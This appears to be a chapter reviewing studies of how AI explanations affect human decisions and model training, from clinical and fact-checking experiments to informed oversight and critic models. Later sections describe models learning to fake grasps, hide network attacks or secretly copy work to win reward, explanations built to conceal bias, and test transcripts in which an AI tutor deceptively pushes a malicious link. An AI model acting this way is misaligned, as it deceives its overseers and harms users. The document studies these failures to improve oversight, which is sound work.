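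Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and explanations did not reduce this loss. If those figures held in a hospital where clinicians sometimes see the standard model and sometimes the biased one, they would need to see the standard one at least 72% of the time for their average accuracy not to fall.

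The problem was visible in the explanations, which highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The pneumonia team's doctors, by contrast, immediately recognized a misleading pattern when they read it as a sentence about asthma. These clinicians saw highlighted parts of an image instead. Like the heat maps of the husky, the highlights didn't show what the model had found in those parts, which may be why they didn't help.

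When a model helps people, almost all of the benefit may come from its answer rather than its reasons. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not significant, and it may have come from looking at the scans again, because the surgeons worked through the three conditions in that order.

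### Empty and misleading reasons

If reasons reassure people merely by being there, a reason with no content should reassure them too. In a 1970s experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library's copying machine. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed, about as many as when the researcher gave a real reason.

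In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same thing with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but the app recommended salad for lunch.

| | No reasons | Empty reasons | Real reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
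| Agreed that they trusted the app's algorithm and recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

One empty reason was that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The groups were tiny. The empty reasons for the meals also promised the best result, and that promise may have persuaded people more than the word "because". Salad was also not clearly a wrong answer. The experiment measured trust and agreement, so it can't show whether people would miss errors. Still, Eiband and colleagues sensibly conclude that experimenters should compare real reasons with empty ones as well as with none.

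A reason can also reassure people by leaving out what they would object to. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a classifier that used race and gender to predict which defendants would flee or reoffend if released on bail. Its rules were readable, so they showed some of their 41 law students the classifier itself. Others saw one of three explanations, each matching at least 97% of the classifier's predictions. The students then said whether they would trust the classifier enough to use it.

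| What the students saw | Share who trusted the classifier |
|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | 9.1% |
| An explanation that mentioned race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation that mentioned none of these | 70% |
| An explanation that mentioned past jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

The most misleading explanation matched 98.2% of the classifier's predictions. This was possible because other facts in the records are correlated with race and gender, and such correlations make surrogates unreliable in general. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more students query the classifier, for example about how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it.

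There were only about ten students in each group, but the differences are too large to dismiss, and they give premise 5 some support. Nearly all the students who saw race and gender in the rules rejected the classifier. Reasons can therefore expose a fault if it appears in them and people recognize it as a fault. The law students knew that a bail decision should not depend on race. The clinicians had a harder task because they had to work out why a highlighted area was irrelevant.

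Unconvincing reasons can instead make people trust a model too little. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. A trainer who reacted this way would be harder to reassure, but might also change many right answers to wrong ones.

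### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

The best reply to these results is that people didn't check the reasons because checking wasn't worth the effort. If checking an explanation takes as long as answering the question, people may as well do the task themselves or trust the system. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is a choice that depends on the effort and benefits involved, not an unavoidable flaw in human thinking.

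One study used mazes to test whether reasons help people catch errors. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI system picked the correct one 80% of the time. Some people also saw the system's route drawn on the maze. When the system was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the drawn route made no difference to overreliance, presumably because people could solve them easily without it. It made no clear difference at 25 by 25 either. At 50 by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the chosen exit, and they were more accurate overall. Checking whether a line crosses a wall is much quicker than searching a large maze.

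The form of the reason mattered as much as its content. People who got the same route as a list of words, such as "left, left, up, right", accepted wrong answers as often as people who had no explanation. When the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.

People also checked more carefully when they had more to gain. Overreliance was lower when a right answer earned a bonus of 50 cents than when it earned one cent. This could matter for training, because trainers have less reason to look for the remaining errors as a model improves. If a right answer pays 50 cents and the system is wrong on one item in five, a perfect check is worth 10 cents on average. That falls to one cent when the system is wrong on only one item in 50.

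These experiments show that reasons can reduce overreliance, so the earlier failures aren't inevitable. But the researchers designed the routes so that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, which real systems don't guarantee. A network that misreads a beer review may still highlight sensible words. The route is also closer to evidence than to a key reason, because people can check it regardless of how the system found the exit.

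### Reasons that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld argue more generally that reasons improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare the maze to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions may take a very long time to find but are quick to check. An encyclopedia passage stating where Einstein was born also lets readers check an answer quickly, provided they trust the encyclopedia.

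Highlighting words in a film review does not help people catch a system's errors. The review may praise the special effects for several sentences and end by calling the film terrible. A system that calls the review positive can highlight the praise, and its reason will look good although its answer is wrong. People also reject right answers that come with bad reasons. Even if they avoid that mistake, they have to solve the problem from scratch, so the reason saves them no work.

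Verification can be partial. If the drawn route crosses a wall, the system's argument fails, but its exit might still be right. Fok and Weld predict that if the question were which of three exits is nearest, one drawn route would barely help, while the shortest routes to all three would. For many predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, no display could let people verify the answer, because the outcome depends on things nobody can know yet.

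To support the claim, they list 29 results from earlier experiments and check whether people given explanations did better than both people alone and the system alone.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Better than both | Better than both, but perhaps not because of the explanation | Not better than both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The pattern may look neater than it is because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. One of the five successes, an experiment with quiz players, appears to be one that Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had listed as a failure because the system alone did better than the team. The claim is also partly true by definition, since a reason that shows whether an answer is right must help people who want the right answer. The more informative finding is that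 the usual explanations rarely show this. Most of the 24 failures and doubtful cases involved lists of important features or highlighted words, the kind of reasons that hybrid systems typically display.

More recent work has not contradicted this. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues as part of the evidence that people who oversee AI systems can fail to detect wrong outputs or to intervene effectively. It says that explanations may be necessary for good oversight, which also requires that errors be detectable, that overseers be capable of detecting them, and that the available interventions work.

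### From advice to training

Fok and Weld limit their claim to individual decisions and say that explanations may still help people debug a model. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches many outputs and redesigns or retrains the system, and a trainer does some of both.

The results on advice apply most directly when trainers give labels, because judging whether a beer review is positive is the same work whether the answer is used as a decision or as training data. If reasons make people accept more wrong answers, as anchoring can, those answers become wrong labels.

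The results apply less well when the trainer can correct the reason itself. In an advice experiment, a bad reason may lead people to reject a right answer. A trainer who spots the bad reason has found something to correct, as the pneumonia team did with the asthma rule, but an experiment that scores only final answers would not count this as a success.

A hybrid system needs reasons that help people check single decisions and reasons that help trainers repair the model. Fok and Weld argue that fidelity hardly matters for a single decision as long as people can verify the answer. But a trainer repairing the model still needs faithful reasons. "Asthma lowers risk" was a faithful reason and led to a useful correction, but a doctor could not use it to predict whether a particular patient would survive.

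One experiment comes close to testing people who correct reasons. In *To Err Is AI!* (2022), Bharos had 234 people judge whether reviews were deceptive, with advice from an AI system that highlighted important words. Some of them also did an exercise in which they corrected the system's highlights and received feedback, which Bharos hoped would teach them when to follow the system. Those people then relied on the system less, but not more appropriately, perhaps because the exercise had drawn attention to its weaknesses early on. Looking for faults in the reasons seems to have made them more suspicious in general without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

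Trainers have one advantage over people who make single decisions, because they need to notice a recurring fault only once. Suppose a fault shows up in the reasons for 20 cases and a trainer has a 10% chance of noticing it each time. A decision-maker with the same chance would miss it in 18 of the 20 cases on average. But the chance that the trainer notices it at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and a single correction might then repair all 20. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent. If trainers don't understand what a highlighted patch of bone means, they will probably miss the fault in the twentieth image for the same reason they missed it in the first.

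## Showing evidence instead of a verdict

In the maze experiments, people caught more errors when they could check the drawn route against the walls. A system can go further by giving people evidence to check without its own verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on the task of judging whether AI-written sentences are accurate, which matters for training chatbots.

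### Sending the doubtful items to people

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's chatbot Gemini. Three trained fact-checkers had labeled each sentence, and the majority label counted as the right answer. A separate version of Gemini learned to check one sentence at a time:

1. It splits the sentence into separate claims.
2. It searches the web for pages that support or contradict each claim.
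3. It selects short quotes from those pages, word for word.
4. It explains whether the quotes support each claim.
5. It rates the whole sentence as accurate or inaccurate.

The AI checked each sentence 50 times. Its most common rating became the verdict, and the share of usable runs that gave this rating became its confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 usable runs rated a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

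The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Single crowd workers without its help were right on 75.1%, and a majority vote of several workers was right on 80.6%. Replacing the AI with people would therefore have lowered accuracy, but people did better where the AI was unsure. Confidence-based routing makes use of this by keeping the AI's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and sending the other items to people. The improvement over the AI alone is

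gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those items)

With a threshold of 0.62, people received 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and the majority of unaided workers on about 71%. This difference of nearly 11 points on 14.6% of the sentences raised the combined accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain may be slightly too high.

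Routing also leaves many errors unchecked. The AI made about 236 errors, and only about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that people received. Nobody would have looked at the other 125, because the AI was fairly confident about them. Active learning also misses errors that a model makes with confidence.

### Ten displays

The researchers then tested which kind of help was most useful on the doubtful sentences. They divided people into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help from the AI, and eight saw different parts of its work, such as the search results, the quotes, the reasoning, the verdicts or the confidence. The last group saw two complete arguments, one for each verdict. Everyone could search the web.

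The table shows how often single raters were right on the 280 sentences under five of the displays.

| Display | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
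| Arguments for both verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.)

Only the search results with quotes significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped raters when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The display that added reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong, so the two effects largely canceled out.

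Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotes may still have been sound when the AI reached the wrong verdict. If the AI found the right page but misinterpreted it, a rater who sees only the page can still interpret it correctly, while one who also sees the AI's reasoning has to notice the mistake first. Showing the verdict alone did no statistically clear harm, but showing it with either the AI's confidence or its quotes and reasoning did. This fits the earlier finding that reasons can make a wrong answer more convincing.

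The AI's selection of quotes also mattered. Raters who saw only search results took the longest and were no more accurate than raters without help. All the displays slowed raters down, so showing evidence also reduces how much feedback they can give in a given time.

### When a verdict is worth showing

These figures also show how good an AI has to be before its reasoning and verdicts are worth adding to the quotes. If s is the share of items the AI gets right, a rater's expected accuracy is

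- 0.793s + 0.64(1 − s) with search results and quotes
- 0.86s + 0.45(1 − s) with reasoning and verdicts as well

Raters do better with quotes when s is below about 74%, and with the fuller display when s is above that. But from about 76%, the AI's own verdict is right more often than a rater with either display, so the developer gets more accurate labels by using the verdict directly. The fuller display is therefore the best choice only when s is between about 74% and 76%.

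This calculation assumes raters would be equally accurate on easier sentences, which is unlikely to be exactly true. But Jain and colleagues also tried different displays at different levels of confidence, and this did no better than a single display. The calculation also covers only the accuracy of labels, and a trainer may need to see the reasoning to correct it.

For the final system, the researchers collected several ratings per sentence from 264 people who saw search results and quotes. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and the majority vote was right on 84.5%. A vote can improve accuracy this much only if people who see the same quotes often make different mistakes. The five trainers in the earlier example, who followed one hint, mostly made the same mistakes.

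Together, the AI and the raters were right on 91.3% of all the sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for routing with unaided raters. People from the earlier rounds could take part again, so practice may explain some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%.

### Practiced raters

In a later round with the same pool of people, individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. They had practiced on these and similar tasks, and some weaker raters may also have dropped out. The quotes no longer gave a significant benefit. The fullest display, which included the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

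The combined system was right on 90.3% of the sentences with unaided raters, 90.5% with raters who saw quotes, and 88.9% with raters who saw everything. Trainers in a hybrid system may do the same work for months, so this result is probably a better guide to their performance than the earlier one.

Jain and colleagues offered some of the less practiced raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time, but this didn't solve the problem. On the sentences the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61% to 67%, but people who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters. In the maze experiments, a bonus had reduced overreliance, perhaps because a line through a wall is easier to check than a factual claim.

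### When people are no better where the AI is unsure

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gain from combining human and AI answers. They collected 1,886 items from nine sources. The items included long stories, graduate science questions, logic puzzles, factual questions that require a web search, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. They compared 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

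The researchers left out one source on which the AI was right 98.3% of the time. They set their thresholds on part of the remaining data and tested them on the other 952 items. The AI was right on 68.9% of these, and the majority of people on 49.9%. The best combination was right on 69.3%, a gain over the AI alone of 0.4 points, or about four items. The experiment had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't establish whether the gain was real.

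A perfect router would have sent people only the 8.9% of items that they got right and the AI got wrong, raising accuracy to 77.8%. Confidence-based routing achieved less than a twentieth of that gain.

The difference between the two experiments is partly due to the tasks. Routing helps only if people are more accurate than the AI on the items they receive. The Google DeepMind raters were more accurate, even without help. In the other experiment, individual people were right on 28.4% of the 122 test items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, while the AI was right on 37.7%. A crowd worker with a search engine can often check a factual claim, but has little chance of working out a chemical synthesis. On the factual questions that required a web search, which are most like the Google DeepMind task, routing to unaided people raised accuracy by 1.6 points. This matches the Google DeepMind gain,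 but amounts to only three of 180 questions.

The quality of the confidence scores also differed. Routing requires scores that are well calibrated and also lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. On the deception transcripts, GPT-5-mini's confidence distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing.

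This is unfortunate, because some of those transcripts offered the best opportunity to combine people and AI. In one set, people noticed when an assistant was steering the conversation to get a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links. Routing by the kind of threat might work better there than routing by confidence, but Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

Xu and colleagues also gave a different form of help. On the items where the AI was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The table shows how often individuals were right.

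| | AI right | AI wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Two likely answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |

The gain was significant only where the AI was right, so the display helped people recognize right suggestions but didn't clearly help them override wrong ones. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but people's accuracy didn't fall where the AI was wrong, so there is no sign that they lost more right answers than they gained. Nobody in this experiment saw evidence without suggested answers, so it doesn't show how well quotes alone would work on these tasks.

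### Evidence beside the verdict

A less drastic option is to show the evidence alongside the verdict. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each reviewed eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. Everyone saw an AI's verdict and its certainty, and could open two evidence documents in the same window. One group saw no written explanation, another saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain. People then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. The researchers chose the claims so that half the verdicts were wrong.

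People accepted 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. Explanations didn't significantly change this. The share of wrong verdicts people accepted was 35.5% without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the AI's certainty.

Participants named the evidence as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. About 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of participants clicked the links, so putting the evidence in the same window may make a large difference. But the explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

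Every group saw a verdict and could open the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show that the evidence protected anyone from wrong verdicts. People may also have been unusually wary because so many verdicts were wrong. Warren and colleagues first asked people to judge the claims themselves, but early testers concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task to draw attention to the AI. A developer who wants independent labels might prefer the original task.

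Evidence can also mislead people. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style. Some found documents with statistics more credible, although numbers alone don't make a source reliable. A system could also select accurate quotes that give a false impression, and a trainer who reads only those quotes would probably not notice.

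### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Trainers can also give their own answer before the system shows its verdict. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of slowing people down. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. It suggested replacements and gave reasons, such as the estimated reduction in carbohydrates.

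Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others saw it only after making an initial decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table shows how often people found the main source of carbohydrates.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Decide first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Slowing people down reversed a little under half of the damage from wrong suggestions. The three methods didn't differ significantly, so deciding first has no proven advantage over a simple delay. People found these designs more complex and gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more.

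The 8% is striking because the error was easy to check. The display listed the ingredients the AI had recognized, and in these cases the list lacked the main source of carbohydrates. People could have compared the list with the photograph. Fok and Weld are probably right that reasons need to let people verify an answer, but people also have to make the effort.

In training, having the trainer decide first also gives the developer an independent label, which stays useful even if the trainer later switches to a wrong answer. Such switches show which displays mislead people. However, the trainer has to make two decisions per item, and the first may become less independent over time, as it did in the apartment experiment.

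### Reasons for two rival answers

A system that argues for both sides gives people no single verdict to follow. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this approach with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They split 80 people into five equal groups and asked them to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. The columns separate the claims by whether the model's ordinary explanation reached the right verdict.

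| Display | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation with a verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

Having the model argue both sides removed the overreliance but also much of the benefit. People most often chose the side that sounded more convincing, and the model could make a false claim sound convincing by inventing facts. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The model repeated that he was third when arguing for the claim, and correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against it. A reader who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which was true.

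Overall, the Wikipedia passages worked at least as well as the two arguments. People spent 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with a single explanation, and this difference may explain why people like explanations. Adding an explanation to the passages appeared to bring back some of the overreliance, though each group had only 16 people.

The two-argument display in the Google DeepMind experiment had a similar problem. It did no clear harm when the AI was wrong, but it didn't help when the AI was right. The researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and the display had twice as much text as the next longest display, so people may have ignored it. When participants in Xu and colleagues' experiment saw rival answers, they tended to favor the AI's first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

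A more selective version addresses the mistake a person is likely to make. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes explanations that compare the system's answer with the one the person gave or would probably give. This could suit trainers who repeat the same mistake, but the comparison reveals the system's answer.

### Questions in place of statements

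A system can also ask questions that lead people towards a conclusion. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people evaluated claims with an AI that responded in different styles. Socratic questioning took 18 seconds longer per claim than a direct answer and didn't significantly improve accuracy. Participants especially disliked the styles that asked questions, although they named Socratic questioning among the styles that made them reflect most.

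Questions might still help people learn. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks and compared how the AI talked to them with how well they detected fake news before getting its help. Guided questions correlated with better detection (0.46), and giving away the answer at the start correlated with worse detection (−0.31). The AI's approach may not have caused these differences, because people who were already good at the task may have had different conversations with it.

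Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each item into smaller questions, answer those it was confident about and pass the rest to people. It then combined all the answers. On the factual questions where the AI had been least confident, this raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 45% to 55%.

But the method failed on all 17 deception transcripts in the test. In one, an AI tutor secretly tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The model turned the conversation into ten questions about gardening, with none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A system that chooses the questions can direct people away from an error as well as towards it.

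### What a transparent component could supply

The reasons from a rule list or a small linear model refer only to features of the case, so the system would need a separate search tool to supply quotes. A transparent component can show similar past cases, as Frank does, but their labels may contain the trainer's own earlier mistakes. The component could also help people find the relevant part of a document. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) describes highlights that score pairs of words from different parts of the input, such as a name in a claim and the same name in a piece of evidence. Such a highlight suggests where to look, and the trainer can still judge the document independently.

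Reasons for rival answers are easy to get from a linear model because some features raise its estimate and others lower it. For the 80-year-old patient in the earlier example, age and rapid breathing raise the estimated risk, while asthma lowers it. A system could list the features on each side and hide the total. Unlike a language model's arguments, these lists can't include invented facts to support the weaker side, and a doctor would still see that asthma was on the wrong list. But when Bansal and colleagues highlighted words supporting both sides of a review, overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

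Rules are also easy to turn into questions. The pneumonia model's rule could become "Should a history of asthma lower this patient's risk?" This question is more useful for training than a general prompt to think carefully, because the answer directly corrects one of the model's reasons.

A transparent component might also improve the routing. When a surrogate and an opaque model disagree about a case, the system can send it to a person even if the opaque model is confident. This could catch some errors that confidence-based routing leaves unchecked, though it would miss any error that both models make.

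Asking for the trainer's answer first works with any kind of model, and it could help avoid the main drawback of showing only evidence. Quotes can help a trainer choose the right label, but they don't show why the opaque model made its prediction. A doctor who saw only medical evidence would never have found the asthma rule. A hybrid system could show the evidence, record the trainer's label, and only then display the model's reasons so the trainer can correct them. None of these experiments tested that sequence, and it would take longer per item than any one of its steps.

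## Reasons written by models that know more than the trainer

A doctor can judge whether a history of asthma should lower a patient's estimated risk because doctors have knowledge of asthma that the pneumonia model lacked. Someone who trains a large language model may not have that advantage. The model can write a program or a proof that the trainer cannot fully check, and the reasons the trainer sees are often a few paragraphs that the same model wrote. All five premises are harder to meet under these conditions, some more than others.

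### A written rationale is another output

In the linear model from the first example, the −0.6 for asthma is one of the numbers that add up to the estimate, so the reason is part of the calculation. When a language model writes "low risk, because her breathing is normal", the same opaque network produces both the rating and the reason, but the rating isn't calculated from the written reason in the same way. A rationale written after the answer can't have influenced it, while one written before it can, though the network may also rely on something missing from the text.

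Such a rationale can still be true, and a researcher can test it like any other displayed reason, in this case by changing the patient's breathing rate. But the sentence includes no number to compare with the result, and a long rationale can mention more factors than a researcher has time to test. A rationale can also conflict with information the model has, as GPT-3.5's false argument about Joe Torre did.

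Premise 1 therefore may not hold for written reasons. A system that displays them uses an opaque model on both sides, even if the text from one side is easy to read.

### Informed oversight

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described the underlying difficulty in 2016 as the problem of informed oversight. To train a model by rewarding good actions, an overseer has to know whatever the model knows that bears on whether an action is good.

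Christiano's example is a model that is supposed to create original art. A painting copied from an obscure artist may look as good as an original one, so an overseer who sees only the painting will reward both. To tell them apart, the overseer needs to know which works the model drew on. If the model looks up pictures in an external memory, the overseer can check which ones it looked at, but this is much harder if the network has memorized the artist's work in its weights.

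Seeing all the data isn't enough either. Suppose a model defends a computer network and the overseer can inspect every bit that crosses it. An attack may still look like ordinary traffic to the overseer, so a model rewarded when the network looks safe could learn to hide attacks instead of stopping them.

An overseer could give a low rating to anything they don't understand. This is safer, but it wastes much of what a capable model can do, since some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. Another option is to have the model explain its actions. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, discusses a version of this that Christiano had raised, in which training maximizes

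reward = overseer's evaluation + informativeness of the explanation

Problems arise when a good explanation would lower the evaluation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copied painting gets 9 points if the overseer thinks it is original and 2 if not. An original painting gets 5, and a full explanation adds 3.

| Action | Evaluation | Explanation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a painting and don't mention it | 9 | 0 | 9 |
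| Copy a painting and explain this | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Paint an original and explain it | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Training would favor the secret copy. If a full explanation were worth more than 4 points, the explained original would earn the most. But an overseer who scores the explanations without knowing about the copying can't tell when one has left it out.

### Feedback on what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, turned part of this problem into mathematics. ("Scalable oversight" is the field's name for supervising models on tasks that people struggle to evaluate.) They assume that a person judges behavior by its features, such as whether a robot has picked up a ball. The true value of the behavior is

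G = Σ λ(ω) × R(ω)

where ω is a feature, λ(ω) is how far the feature is really present, and R(ω) is how much the person likes it. But the person can only react to what they believe happened, so their feedback is

F = Σ ε(ω) × R(ω)

where ε(ω) is how far they believe the feature to be present.

Lang and Forré take an example from a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators who watched videos believed the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it. As an invented example, suppose an evaluator values a grasp at 10 and having the hand near the ball at 1. The hand is near the ball in every case, and the evaluator knows this.

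| What happened | Reason shown | Belief in a grasp | Feedback | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand in front of the ball | None | 0.9 | 10 | 1 |
| Real grasp, partly hidden from view | None | 0.6 | 7 | 11 |
| Hand in front of the ball | "The palm is 4 cm short of the ball" | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hand in front of the ball | "The fingers have closed around the ball" | 1 | 11 | 1 |

Without reasons, the fake grasp gets more reward than the real one, so training would teach the robot to fake it. The true reason in the third row reverses this, and the false one in the last row increases the fake grasp's advantage. Whether premise 2 holds depends on whether the model writes a true reason or a false one, and an evaluator who can't see behind the hand can't tell which it is. A second camera would help more than either reason. Similarly, the Google DeepMind raters did better with quotes from web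 pages alone than with the quotes plus the AI's reasoning.

Lang and Forré propose a different remedy, which is to leave the evaluator's belief alone and interpret the feedback correctly. If the developer knows that the evaluator's belief in a grasp was 0.9 in the first row, the feedback shows that

0.9 × R(grasp) + R(near) = 10

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation. Suppose the evaluator also watches a video in which the hand is near the ball and obviously open, and gives it 1 point. Then R(near) must be 1 and R(grasp) 10. The developer can use these values to reward real grasps, even though the evaluator rewarded a fake one. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all the observations are varied enough, in a precise linear-algebra sense, to cover the combinations of features that can occur.

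Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can list a real person's features and beliefs exactly, which is the weak point of this approach. They show that a looser model can replace an exact one if it can represent everything the exact one could, and they suggest building it from a language model's internal representations. The work is theoretical, and the suggestion to use a language model is only preliminary.

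The two formulas also give a standard for displayed reasons, which should change ε but not R. A reason can improve the feedback by informing the evaluator about what happened, but if it changes what the evaluator values, it defeats the purpose of asking. How much this matters depends on why developers ask people for feedback. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who apply the designers' own preferences, annotators who provide evidence about facts, and annotators who have some authority to decide how a model should behave. A persuasive rationale does the most damage to the last role, because the developer wanted to learn the annotators' own preferences.

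### Critics that help people find flaws

A model can also write reasons against an answer. In a critique, the model claims that the answer has a particular flaw, and a person may be able to check that claim without judging the whole answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022).

Researchers trained a language model to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticize such summaries. People then looked for flaws in summaries of long passages. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, each with the model's estimate of how helpful it was. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and made hard to notice.

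| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

This is some of the better evidence for premise 5, because the researchers knew which flaws people should find. It also bears on premise 3, since people reported more flaws and needed only a little more time. The share of valid reports barely changed, so the number of invalid ones must have risen with the total, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. People edited only 15% of the critiques they used, so many may have accepted the model's wording without much thought.

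The researchers also compared how well models could tell whether an answer had a flaw with how well they could describe the flaw. They found no clear sign that description was catching up with detection as models grew. Even the larger models seemed to have information about flaws that they left out of their critiques. A critique that lists no flaws therefore gives a trainer only weak evidence that the answer is sound. A system could show the trainer the model's estimate that an answer is flawed as a hint, even when the model can't describe the flaw.

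Two years later, OpenAI tried critics on a harder and more practical task. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. The training worked as follows:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug.
2. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
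3. They rated several critiques of the altered code, including whether each one caught the bug.
4. A reward model learned to predict the ratings, and the critic trained to score well on it.

CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code alone. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they sometimes lacked knowledge the task required, such as how a particular library works. On code with ChatGPT's own errors rather than inserted ones, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

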